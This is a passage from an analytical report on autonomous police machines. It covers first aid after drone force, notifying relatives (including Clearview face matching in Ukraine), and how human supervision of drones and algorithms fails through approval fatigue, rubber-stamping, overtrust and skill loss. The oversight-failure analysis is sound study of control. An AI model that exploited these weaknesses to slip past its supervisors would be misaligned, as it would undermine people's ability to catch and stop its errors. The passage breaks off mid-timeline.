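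Controlling bleeding is harder to automate. To apply a tourniquet to a leg, a robot would have to find the wound under clothing, lift the leg, pass a strap underneath, and tighten it until the bleeding stopped, while the patient may be screaming and pulling away. If the wound is in the groin, a tourniquet won't work and someone has to press on the wound or pack it. Robots for these tasks remain experimental. A successful test on a manikin shows that a robot can handle the strap, but not that it can safely treat a person who is kicking and could lose a leg if the strap is in the wrong place.

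Ultrasound can reveal blood inside the abdomen or chest that the cameras in DARPA's triage contest could not detect. Doctors have examined patients by remotely controlling robotic ultrasound arms, usually with an assistant beside the patient. Researchers have tested more autonomous scanning largely on artificial bodies and healthy volunteers. Even a perfect scan can't stop the bleeding, though it could move a patient to the front of the queue for surgery.

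Robots can also carry people out of danger. Ukrainian forces have used remotely driven ground vehicles to bring wounded soldiers back from the front. The soldier must usually climb on or have someone load him. An autonomous vehicle could probably follow a mapped route back to an ambulance. Picking up an unconscious man is much more difficult because moving him could worsen a spinal injury. Laying him on his back could also block his airway, as may have happened in Moscow. If he is in a burning building, a rough rescue is still better than leaving him there.

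Simulations of defibrillator delivery by drone can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues report that in an Italian park, a simulated patient received a first shock an average of 2.2 minutes after the call when a drone brought the defibrillator, compared with 12.4 minutes when a bystander had to fetch one. The participants knew their task and were not under the distress of a real emergency. In the Swedish calls, which involved real patients, most of the people receiving compressions never had the drone's defibrillator attached.

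### When the injured person may still be dangerous

An ambulance crew at a road crash can usually approach the driver immediately, but after police have used force, the injured person may still be holding a weapon, and medics often wait until officers say it is safe. An officer who has shot a man can kick his knife away, handcuff him and then press on the wound. Giving aid therefore requires hands to remove the weapon as well as to treat the wound.

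Suppose an autonomous police drone fires its electric-shock darts at the man in the supermarket car park. He falls and cracks his head on the kerb. The knife is under his arm, and the nearest officer is eight minutes away. The drone has called an ambulance and can hover above him and report whether he is breathing, but it can't turn him on his side.

The software could ask a shopper to help. Swedish dispatchers often asked a bystander to fetch the defibrillator, but here the software would be asking an untrained person to kneel beside a man who had a knife a minute ago. A human officer would need a very good reason to do that. The software would have to judge whether the man was unconscious or pretending, and if it was wrong, the shopper could get hurt. If it asked nobody, the shopper would be safe, but the man might choke.

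The drone's weapon also endangers people who come to help. If a nurse runs towards the injured man with scissors to cut away his shirt, the drone may mistake her for a second attacker. It therefore needs a way to stop targeting people near him, such as locking its weapon after it fires. But a locked weapon can't protect the nurse if he gets up and attacks her. A police officer would face the same trade-off, but could stand between them or hold his arm while she worked.

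A machine can still do some useful things in those eight minutes. If the man is conscious, it can tell him through a loudspeaker to throw the knife away and press on his wound. It can drop a dressing within his reach. It can also show the medics live pictures of his hands and the knife, so that they don't wait longer than they need to. It is unclear whether he would follow instructions from a machine that has just given him an electric shock, and the experiments on obedience to robots did not test anything like this.

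Having a person control the drone remotely would not solve the problem. She might judge better whether the man was still dangerous and whether to call for help, but she couldn't roll him over either. Treatment requires someone close enough to touch him, and a remotely controlled weapon can leave an injured person with nobody nearby, just as an autonomous one can.

### Could a machine that only injures satisfy Principle 5(c)?

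Using a machine that can't treat people does not by itself breach the principle, any more than using a rifle does, because officers can meet it by calling an ambulance. The principle requires the police who deployed the machine to arrange for a person to reach the casualty "at the earliest possible moment".

That phrase could be read in two ways. Suppose an armed robot guards a depot alone, and the nearest ambulance is 12 minutes away. If the robot shoots an intruder and calls the ambulance at once, then on a lenient reading aid came as early as possible, since nobody could have arrived sooner. But if the police had posted an officer there instead, she could have pressed on the wound within a minute of making sure that the intruder was no longer a threat. DARPA's categories allowed five minutes for severe bleeding. On the lenient reading, the police could make a slow response lawful by not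 posting any officers at the site.

*Finogenov* supports the stricter reading. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether the authorities had prepared properly, as well as whether the medics at the theatre had worked as fast as they could with what they had. It counted missing information, equipment and coordination against the state. By that reasoning, police who remove the person who could have given first aid are responsible for the delay. Principle 3 of the United Nations text also calls for careful evaluation of incapacitating weapons before police use them. Such an evaluation would miss much of what went wrong in Moscow if it measured the strength of the shock but not the time until treatment.

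This argument is limited because the Court said that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden and requires only feasible measures. If a gunman is killing people in a remote village and the nearest officer is 40 minutes away, a machine that stopped him might save many lives even though nobody could treat him quickly. The machine would not have caused that delay, because nobody took an officer away from the village. The rules on force would still determine whether police may use the machine at all, but the wait for an ambulance would not by itself rule out its use.

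An unattended armed system could therefore satisfy Principle 5(c) only if people were nearby to help. The machine would have to send an alert as soon as it fired, stating what weapon it had used and where the injured person was, and medics would have to know in advance how to treat the injury. Someone with the power to restrain the person would have to be close, and the machine would have to let rescuers approach. If it lost its radio link, it would have to stop using force, because it could no longer call for help.

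Before deploying an armed machine, police could estimate how much it would delay treatment of the people it shoots. They could have it fire at a manikin at a time unknown to the responders, and measure how long it takes for someone to begin treating the wound by hand. They could then repeat the exercise with an officer in the machine's place. If treatment began after 12 minutes with the machine and after one minute with the officer, the machine would have delayed it by 11 minutes, longer than many people with severe bleeding can survive.

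## Notifying relatives

While medics treat the man in the supermarket car park, his mother may be calling his phone, because a shopper has posted a video of the shooting and she thinks she recognises his jacket. Under Principle 5(d), the police must notify her promptly because they injured him. An officer has to identify him, confirm his identity, and work out whom to tell and when. The officer then has to break the news, answer questions, and either stay with the family or arrange for someone else to.

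A computer can text a thousand families in a minute, so its ability to send notifications doesn't need a trial. It is harder to make sure that the message is accurate, that it reaches the right person, and that the recipient isn't alone on a motorway when they read it.

### Speed against certainty

According to the College of Policing's *New guidance helps officers confirm identity of someone who has died* (2026), officers in England and Wales now need more than one source of evidence to identify a dead person, and a second officer or a supervisor should review the decision. Documents found at the scene are only a starting point, because a dead man may be wearing a borrowed coat with someone else's driving licence in it. Before formally telling a family about a death, officers should "accept nothing, believe nothing, check everything".

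Because all of this takes time and families may be waiting, the College also advises officers to speak to a family before formally confirming the identity, if it is highly likely that their relative was involved. Coroner Talk, an American training site for death investigators, advises notifying families as soon as possible, but only after positive identification. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because in the College's early conversation officers warn the family that their relative may be among the victims, and formal notification still waits until the identity is confirmed.

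A crash in Indiana in April 2006 shows why identity checks matter. A truck hit a van from Taylor University and killed five people. Officials identified one of the dead as Whitney Cerak, a student, and a badly injured survivor as another student, Laura Van Ryn. The two looked alike, and the survivor's face was swollen and bandaged. The Ceraks held a funeral, and the Van Ryns sat at the survivor's bedside for about five weeks before they learned that she was Whitney and that Laura had died.

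No computer was involved in that mistake. A family spent weeks beside the wrong young woman, so even recognition by close relatives is weaker evidence than most people assume. An early warning of the kind the College recommends could have given both families the terrible but accurate news that their daughters had been in the van and that nobody was yet sure which of them had survived.

Speed matters more when the injured person is alive. A mother who learns within ten minutes that her son is in surgery may reach the hospital before he dies, and she could miss that chance if police wait for a fingerprint check. If they have the wrong man, she crosses the city in terror, which is cruel, but she learns of the mistake when she arrives. A false report of a death can go uncorrected for weeks. Police could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence before reporting an injury than before reporting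 a death, and software that used one threshold for both would be too slow to report injuries or too quick to report deaths.

### Face recognition and the Russian dead

The largest known use of software for this purpose was in Russia's war in Ukraine. In March 2022, Ukraine's vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that his country was using face recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and trace their families (The Japan Times, 2022). The software came from Clearview AI, an American company that collects pictures from social media and elsewhere on the public internet.

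According to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2022), Ukrainian officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers in the first 50 days of the invasion. The IT Army, a volunteer group that takes direction from the government, said it had used the identifications to tell 582 families that a relative had died. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because many of the searches were on prisoners. They also don't show how many identifications were correct.

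A match also helped with the search for relatives. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said scanning one body could lead to family photographs, social media posts and details of relationships. About a tenth of the company's 20 billion images came from VKontakte, Russia's biggest social network, so a match often led to a page where the dead man's friends and family could be contacted.

The volunteers also sent some families photographs of the corpses. The IT Army published a video of what it said were the conversations that followed. In it, one person replies that the picture is faked, and a mother who was sent a photograph of a body in the dirt asks, "Do you want me to die?" The Post could not verify these exchanges. Stephanie Hare, a surveillance researcher, called contacting soldiers' parents "classic psychological warfare" and asked how people would react if Russians did it to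 Ukrainian mothers.

There were good reasons to tell the families. Journal News' *Complex questions as face recognition tech joins Ukraine war*, which carries an AFP report, notes that Russia's last official toll was just under 500 dead and that the government had not updated it for weeks. Fedorov said that many families had claimed the remains, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*. A mother may well want to know that her son is dead, even if the news comes from the enemy, but she can be told without the photograph of his face or the lecture about the war that people chose to add. An automatic message giving his name, the evidence and a number to call about his body would have been kinder than what some volunteers sent.

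Another critic, the digital rights group Privacy International, called on Clearview to stop its work in Ukraine because its tool might, for example, mistake civilians for soldiers. Ton-That maintains the tool is accurate even when a face is badly damaged. But ZME Science cites a US Department of Energy report that face recognition works much less well on decomposing bodies, which is a serious limit on a battlefield, where a body may lie for days.

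### Why a high score is not confirmation

Even an extremely accurate system can produce many wrong names when it searches a database this large. Suppose that the software compares a dead man's face with 20 billion images and wrongly accepts only one in every 100 billion. This error rate is illustrative, and for simplicity each image shows a different person. The average number of false matches per search is

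20 billion ÷ 100 billion = 0.2.

Now suppose that half of the dead men have a picture in the database and that the software finds it 90% of the time. That gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true matches per search. The share of all matches that are correct is then

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.2) ≈ 69%.

Although the software rejects 99.999999999% of wrong images, nearly a third of the matches that score high enough to pass would name the wrong man. If a man has no picture in the database, any match is wrong, however high it scores.

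A smaller database would produce far fewer false matches. If an army identified its own dead by searching a million personnel photographs, the same software would produce about one false match in every 100,000 searches. But this estimate assumes that errors are random, and the software is much more likely to confuse a man with his brother than with a stranger. If both brothers are soldiers, the army could tell their mother that the wrong son has died.

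A second source of evidence reduces false matches more than requiring a higher score does. If a fingerprint check wrongly passes one man in 1,000 and always passes the right one, the 0.2 false matches fall to 0.0002, or about one error for every 2,250 correct identifications. But the check has to be independent. An officer who compares the dead man's face with the photograph the software found is judging the same resemblance that produced the match. The College of Policing's *Disaster victim identification* (2013) describes how British police identify disaster victims by comparing scientific records from before and after death. Software could make those comparisons faster, but someone has to obtain the earlier records first, often from the family.

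### The right relative at the right moment

Once the police know who the dead person is, they have to decide whom to tell. The AAFS Standards Board's *Best Practice Recommendations for Communicating with Next of Kin* (2025), draft American guidance for coroners and medical examiners, defines next of kin as those with the closest legally recognised relationship to the dead person. It recommends having a policy on which relatives to contact, when and how. Many death investigation offices have had no policy on dealing with families, according to a commission whose views the US Department of Justice published.

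A system could search a population register for the legal next of kin in seconds, but it might find the wife a man left four years ago and miss the woman he lives with. Coroner Talk recommends telling everyone in the household, including roommates and unmarried partners, and Principle 5(d) also mentions close friends. Social media could fill some of the gaps, but a woman who appears in most of his photographs may be his sister or someone who has a restraining order against him. If he is conscious, the best method is to ask him, since he may want his brother to know but not his father.

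The right moment to tell a relative is also difficult to judge from a distance. A text can arrive while she is driving, or appear on a tablet that her six-year-old is using. An officer at the door can see that a birthday party is going on and ask to speak to her in another room. Software with access to her phone could perhaps tell that she was at home and not moving, but this would mean tracking a woman who isn't suspected of anything.

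### What officers should say

Most guidance is to notify relatives in person. LAPD (2021) trains Los Angeles officers not to notify families by phone. If the relatives live in another city, police there should visit them. LAPD also reminds officers that the family will always remember the moment, including the face and voice of the person who told them.

The College of Policing's *Suicide and bereavement response* says officers speaking to relatives should use the dead person's name, never "the body" or "the deceased", and avoid police jargon. They shouldn't rush, make promises they can't keep, leave without giving details of where to find support, or leave a bereaved person alone. A neighbour may be able to stay with them. *The Police and Bereaved Parents*, by The Compassionate Friends, a charity for bereaved parents, advises against euphemisms such as "passed away", which a parent in shock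 might misunderstand for a few seconds.

Healthtalk's *Messages to professionals and policy-makers about bereavement due to traumatic death* collects advice from bereaved people, who ask police to say "accident" only when they are sure that nobody was responsible. This matters even more when an officer shot the person, because the police then have an interest in how the family first hears the story, and the family may have a right to an investigation. A fixed template could be better than an officer in these cases, because it could give the name, the place, the time and the fact that police used force without suggesting who was to blame.

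Language models could follow most of these rules about wording, and would probably lapse into terms like "the deceased" less often than a nervous constable. They could also help answer families' questions. The AAFS Standards Board lists 21 common ones, such as where their relative is, whether they can see him and whether there is a charge for an autopsy. It notes that grieving people may struggle to take in and remember what they hear, and recommends giving the information in several forms and languages. An automatic service could repeat the answers at any hour to relatives who did not take them in the first time. However, the board wants a forensic pathologist to explain complicated findings, and some questions, such as a father's about whether his son was frightened, have no standard answer.

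An automated caller would also change what the police know about the family. In its guidance on suicide, the College of Policing acknowledges a tension between officers' duties to comfort relatives and to treat the death as suspicious. It says officers should record reactions that might be suspicious. An officer writes down what strikes her, but a machine would probably record every relative's full reaction, and detectives could search the recordings later.

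Principle 5(d) does not require a visit, and a text message would satisfy its wording. The demand that a person notify relatives comes from police practice and from what bereaved people say they want, so it matters whether good evidence supports it.

### How much the manner of telling matters

*Notification of Unexpected, Violent and Traumatic Death* (De Leo, Zammarrelli and colleagues, 2020), a review of 60 studies, describes bad notifications as a source of lasting distress that can affect how people grieve. *Someone is to blame* (2025) likewise links insensitive notification after a suicide to a higher risk of mental disorder. De Leo and colleagues conclude that a phone call should not be the only way to report a traumatic death if there is any alternative.

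The evidence for this is weaker than the confident tone of the guidance suggests. Twenty-four of the 60 studies were conceptual or narrative pieces, and too few were quantitative to combine their results. It is also hard to separate the effect of how relatives are told from the effect of the death itself. A woman whose son died violently may have nightmares however gently the police spoke to her, and the most distressed relatives may remember the officer more harshly.

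*The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* (2023), a meta-analysis, combined two studies with 171 patients and found no average difference in symptoms of post-traumatic stress between those told by phone and those told in person. The result was too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. Four studies with 678 patients also found no clear difference in satisfaction, though most of the satisfaction studies had a high risk of bias. Patients receiving bad medical news usually have a doctor to go back to and some idea of what is coming. A mother who learns that police have shot her son has neither, so these results can't show that a phone call would do her no harm, though they do suggest that being in the same room is not the only thing that matters.

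Police visits also fall short of the guidance. *An Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention E-Learning Program for Police Officers (COPS)* (2021) describes death notification as one of the tasks police officers dislike most. Officers still often deliver the news on the doorstep or by phone, leave as soon as they can and provide no aftercare. Of 28 sets of guidelines and related articles in *Best Practices for Notification of Unexpected, Violent, and Traumatic Death* (2023), 19 dealt with care after the notification. The officers' failings are mostly in staying and helping, which a machine is least able to do, even if it never hurried. More training for officers would be a more direct remedy.

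### A text message and a face on a screen

Two well-known cases show what people object to when technology carries the news. Neither involved an autonomous system.

Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Sixteen days later, shortly before Malaysia's prime minister announced the news on television, Malaysia Airlines sent relatives a text message saying it had to assume "beyond any reasonable doubt" that the aircraft was lost and that nobody had survived. Many people found this shockingly cold. The airline replied that it had told families in person or by telephone wherever it could, and had also sent the text so that nearly 1,000 relatives would hear from the airline before they heard from the media.

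That is a reasonable defence of the timing. The text served as a written record for relatives who had already spoken to a member of staff, but for the others it was a death notice with nobody to answer questions. It was also worded with great certainty, although the conclusion rested on an analysis of satellite signals and searchers had found no wreckage. The first confirmed piece of the aircraft was not found until July 2015, on the island of Réunion. The analysis appears to have been right that the flight ended in the ocean, but families with no body and no wreckage would obviously ask how anyone could know. The text gave them nobody to explain this or stay with them while they argued.

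The second case took place in March 2019 at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. Ernest Quintana, aged 78, was in intensive care with his granddaughter beside him when a robot rolled in with a doctor on its video screen. The doctor told him that his lungs were beyond treatment and that he might not live to go home. He died within days. His family protested that a human being should have come to tell him. Kaiser Permanente said that the video visit followed earlier in-person conversations with doctors and that a staff member was in the room, but it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

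A human doctor chose every word, so on Sharkey's scale of control this was as far from autonomy as possible. Quintana was hard of hearing and struggled to understand the voice from the machine, so his granddaughter had to repeat to him that he was dying. A doctor at the bedside could have moved to his better ear, or noticed that she was delivering the news and taken over. The doctor could also have sat down, held the patient's hand or waited for Quintana's wife to arrive. Nobody had asked the family whether they would accept such news by video. Captions might have solved the hearing problem, but fixing the others would have required someone to be in the room or to ask the family first.

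### The same words from a machine

A doctor on a screen can seem too distant, and words that no person wrote may seem even more so. Rubin and colleagues tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). They gave participants empathic replies written by a language model, telling some that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI.

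Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, and they felt more positive and less negative after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and much less from replies that showed an understanding of the situation. Participants who believed a human had replied still felt less supported if they suspected that AI had helped.

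Sympathy may be valuable partly because it is hard for the person who offers it. An officer who says "I'm so sorry" has driven to the house and dreaded the conversation, whereas the same words from software show only that someone programmed it to say such things. If this is right, better wording would not make the software's sympathy as valuable as the officer's. Hiding the source would be a poor solution, because the police would have to deceive grieving relatives and would lose much of the benefit once the relatives suspected the deception.

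Other results are more favourable to machines. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (2025), found that readers preferred an AI's replies to those of trained crisis workers, and that a preference for AI over human replies could survive disclosure of the source. The readers were judging replies to other people's troubles, which is easier than being in trouble themselves. Their preference fits the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI seemed more empathetic than the canvassers. So labelling a message as AI-written can lower its value and still leave it no worse than what a tired or clumsy person would say.

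None of these experiments involved telling someone of a death. A person describing a bad week to a researcher already knows the facts and wants sympathy, whereas a mother at her front door needs the facts first. It may make little difference to her whether a person or a machine tells her "he is alive and in surgery." The findings of Rubin and colleagues are therefore a better argument against automating comfort than against automating information.

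### A message now or a visit later

Supporters of automatic messages can point out that a visit takes time, and that relatives may otherwise learn of the death from a stranger's video. Coroner Talk warns that too many people are devastated by learning of a death from the media. The strength of this argument depends on how many families are waiting to be notified.

In a hypothetical disaster with 300 families to notify, 30 pairs of officers would have ten families each to visit. If each visit took two hours, including the drive, the last family would hear after 20 hours. By then the names would probably be online. An immediate message might spare some people most of a day of waiting for news, though sending more officers or phoning first would also shorten the wait.

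After a police shooting, the police usually have only one family to notify. Officers from the nearest station can often reach the home within an hour, and if the family lives in another city, the police there can go. A long silence usually means that the police have not confirmed who was shot or have not made the visit a priority. An automatic message can't confirm the person's identity, and it would let the police neglect the visit.

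The case for automating notification is strongest when someone is injured. As soon as an injured man gave his name and his mother's number, a machine could send her a message that he is hurt, with the name of his hospital and whom to call. She can act on that at once. The message must not say that he will recover, because he may be dead by the time she arrives, and she will remember what she was told.

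When someone has died, even a careful holding message gives the news away. If a text asks a woman to stay at home because officers are coming, she will guess why and be alone with that guess until they arrive. To avoid leaving her in dread, the message would have to reach her only minutes before a person did, or include a phone number that someone answers immediately.

After a disaster, families often wait for days at a hotel or an information centre, and staff could use that time to ask each of them how they want to receive news of their relative. The AAFS Standards Board recommends recording such preferences and considering them. One father may want a text as soon as anyone knows, while another may want to wait until his wife is with him and someone can tell them both in person. Software could keep track of 300 different answers more reliably than exhausted officers could. The police can't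 ask in advance about an unexpected shooting, so they have to guess what the family would prefer, and most of what bereaved people have told researchers and charities supports telling them in person.

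## How human supervision works and fails

People supervise many of the machines described so far. A pilot watches the defibrillator drone, a reviewer listens to the gunshot recording, and a dispatcher decides whether to act on a cardiac arrest alert. The protection a supervisor provides depends on what she can see, how much time she has, and how many machines she is watching.

### From noticing to stopping

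A supervisor has to notice that something is going wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and intervene before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the drone over the supermarket car park is six seconds from firing its electric-shock darts when the man drops his knife, and the software doesn't register the change. The officer at the console needs two seconds to notice his empty hand, three to check for a second knife, one to decide and one to press the button. With these invented times, she needs seven seconds, so the drone fires before she can stop it. A better button would barely help, because most of the delay comes from noticing and understanding.

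She may also never get the chance to notice. In his 2026 report on teams of people and drone swarms in disasters, Longo points out that software has already filtered, combined and scored what operators see. If the officer's screen shows a red box around the man but not how uncertain the knife detection is, she has little reason to check it.

### Approve, veto or stop

Supervision usually takes one of three forms, which differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing.

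| Arrangement | If the supervisor does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The machine waits | She approves without thinking, or too late |
| Time-limited veto | The machine acts when the time runs out | She is busy, or needs longer to decide |
| Monitoring with a stop button | The machine carries on | She notices too late, or stopping is itself dangerous |

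If a system needs an officer's approval to use force, it won't fire while she is distracted. Approval therefore looks like the safest form of supervision for the use of force, but she may get into the habit of saying yes. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who only "reflexively" presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The risk grows with the number of requests. If a system asks an officer to approve 200 harmless drone flights in a shift, she will probably give the 201st request the same half-second, even if it is for something else. It would be better to let the harmless flights go ahead and ask her only about the few actions that could hurt someone.

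A veto is a poor safeguard against the use of force, for the reasons Sharkey gave about his level 4. It can suit the delivery of aid, because the aid still arrives if the supervisor isn't paying attention.

A stop button works well when trouble develops slowly. If a search drone drifts away from its assigned moor, the supervisor may have several minutes to bring it back. The button is nearly useless for stopping a gunshot. Stopping a machine can also do harm. A mechanical chest-compression device that stops leaves the patient without circulation, and a drone that switches off above a crowd could fall on people. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how each machine can stop safely. For example, under the American military's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh analyse, a weapon that can't complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions should end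 the attack or ask for further instructions.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Police forces hope to save staff by giving each supervisor several machines. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a formula for the largest number she can manage:

number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

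Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she then needs to restore it to peak performance. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other machines she can attend to while the first runs alone. Adding one for the first machine gives the total she can supervise.

If an officer can leave each drone alone for four minutes and each intervention takes one minute, she can supervise (4 ÷ 1) + 1 = 5 drones. If a fight breaks out and she can leave a drone for only thirty seconds, the formula gives (0.5 ÷ 1) + 1 = 1.5, so she can supervise only one. Within five minutes, an officer who was coping with five drones may have four too many and no time to find four colleagues. Crandall and colleagues expect this effect because uncertainty grows faster in cluttered surroundings.

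The result is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines need her one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. In the example with five drones, each needs her for a fifth of the time, so she is busy every minute. If the drones needed her independently and at random, two or more would need her at the same moment about 26% of the time, even without counting any still waiting from earlier. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten laboratory robots would be busy for only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In police work, several drones would often need help at once, because one thunderstorm can affect every drone in a city.

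The number of robots one person can supervise varies widely with the task. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drone fleets on inspection work, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were launches that took five seconds, and the rest took roughly 38 to 51 seconds. Those figures imply that one person could manage nine to twelve drones. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a limit of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that could not, which round down to two robots and one.

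Even these limits may be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimated how many robots people could manage. They distinguish how long a robot can work by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. A supervisor who underestimates this time wastes attention on a drone that is doing fine, while one who overestimates it returns too late.

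The formula also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A police force that tolerates worse flying or slower searches can give each supervisor more drones without changing the technology. The formula also assumes that performance declines gradually, so that a supervisor who returns in time can correct the problem. But a machine pointing a weapon at someone can go from harmless to fatal in under a second, so its neglect time is close to zero. The formula still allows one such machine per supervisor, but even one is too many if it can fire before she can react.

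### What regulators and police programmes allow

American drone pilots may normally fly only one aircraft at a time, so police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to give a pilot more. In September 2025 the FAA allowed one pilot at the Las Vegas police department to oversee up to four drones at once. Early in 2026 it simplified the process and approved 12 more public safety agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content from Skydio, which makes the drones.

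By the formula, one pilot can manage four drones if she can leave each alone for at least three times as long as an intervention takes. That seems realistic for the uses Skydio describes. A pilot sends a fresh drone to replace one that is low on battery, or answers a new call while the first drone flies itself home, so one of the drones needs little attention. It seems much less realistic if the drones are watching four separate fights, yet the same limit of four applies. The FAA is responsible for the safety of aircraft and of people on the ground beneath them, so its approval is good evidence that a pilot can keep four drones from crashing, but much weaker evidence that she can follow what is happening below all of them.

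These arrangements could spread quickly. More than 1,000 American public safety agencies had received waivers connected with drone-as-first-responder programmes by February 2026, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). In April, DRONERESPONDERS (2026), a non-profit group that promotes drones for emergency services, called for a single national waiver that would include standing permission for missions with several drones.

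The FAA has also proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the rule would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights. In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA observes that the industry increasingly relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe. The agency would assess each plan to fly multiple drones individually, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA submitted its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, before making the text public.

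### Following the robot

A supervisor with only one machine and plenty of time can still fail if she trusts it too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot directed the volunteers towards an exit they had not used before, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the door they knew.

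The volunteers were evacuees rather than trained supervisors, and some may have guessed that the fire was staged. Following the robot in the main experiment was not obviously foolish, since a building's own robot might well know a closer exit. The follow-up results are harder to explain this way, but very few people took part.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2017 some of the same researchers published experiments in which people found their way through a virtual maze with or without a robot guide. Participants lost much of their trust in a robot that performed badly, and those who trusted it less tended to go on without it. This was a different test, however, and a maze on a screen is much less frightening than a smoky corridor. Fear and time pressure may make people follow a machine they have reason to doubt, in which case supervisors would be least critical in emergencies. But the Copenhagen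 dispatchers also worked under time pressure, and they ignored many correct alerts. A police force therefore can't assume that its supervisors will always err in the same direction.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments have made human oversight a condition of using algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight that any of these policies calls for.

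An organization can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. An employee with discretion has real power but may use it badly. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms, typically by detaining defendants whom the software recommended for release, and their overrides have made racial disparities worse.

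The policies that ask for meaningful oversight don't define it precisely, but they generally expect the supervisor to be able to disagree with the system, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that meeting these conditions helps. In several experiments, explanations did not improve how people used algorithmic predictions, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The task itself is also odd, since staff are asked to catch the mistakes of software their agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

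His second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. If a council would refuse to buy a face recognition system that is usually wrong, it shouldn't change its mind because an officer will check the matches. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned supervision works, and to get public approval, before they use it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let the algorithms run unsupervised.

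Green's case against assuming that supervision works is persuasive, but it applies better to some kinds of supervision than others. Much of Green's evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't check that directly. A supervisor who can get information the software doesn't have is in a better position, like the Dallas pilot whose camera showed that the reported gun was a phone. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

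### Supervisors who lose the skill to intervene

Supervision may also get worse the longer someone does it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this can happen with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. An agent keeps asking its user for permission to continue, and after enough requests the user stops reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. She also loses track of what the agent has done, and because she gets less practice at the work itself, she becomes less able to recognise mistakes. The paper cites research in which even experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

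They also warn that careless approvals could lead later versions of an AI model to repeat the approved mistakes, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

Their paper is a position paper based largely on studies of programming and office work, so it doesn't show how quickly a police pilot would lose her skills. But drone pilots could plausibly lose skills in the same way. A pilot whose drone has flown itself for a year may have to take over in a strong gust, when she is most out of practice and the flying is probably the hardest she has ever done. Regular manual flights would help, though they would take up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

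Longo describes how an organisation can weaken a supervisor's judgement even if she keeps her skills. An early choice about which alerts to display becomes part of the training, and later part of the official procedure. A legal duty to exercise judgement becomes a box she must tick on the screen. She is still formally responsible, but may have no practical way to pause the operation or report that the system's categories don't fit what she sees. His report is a critical review of existing literature, so these are risks to look for rather than measured effects.

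Some designers of swarm systems want software to estimate operators' mental workload, for example from brain signals, and take over some of their tasks when they are overloaded. This might let an operator concentrate on the most serious problem, but it would also transfer decisions to the software when the scene is busiest, which is probably when the software is least reliable.

### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

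On the evening of 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of Doritos. He was waiting for a lift home from Kenwood High School after football practice. Software called Omnilert, which searches the pictures from the school system's security cameras for guns, had raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

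- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent out an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: the school system's director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a member of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
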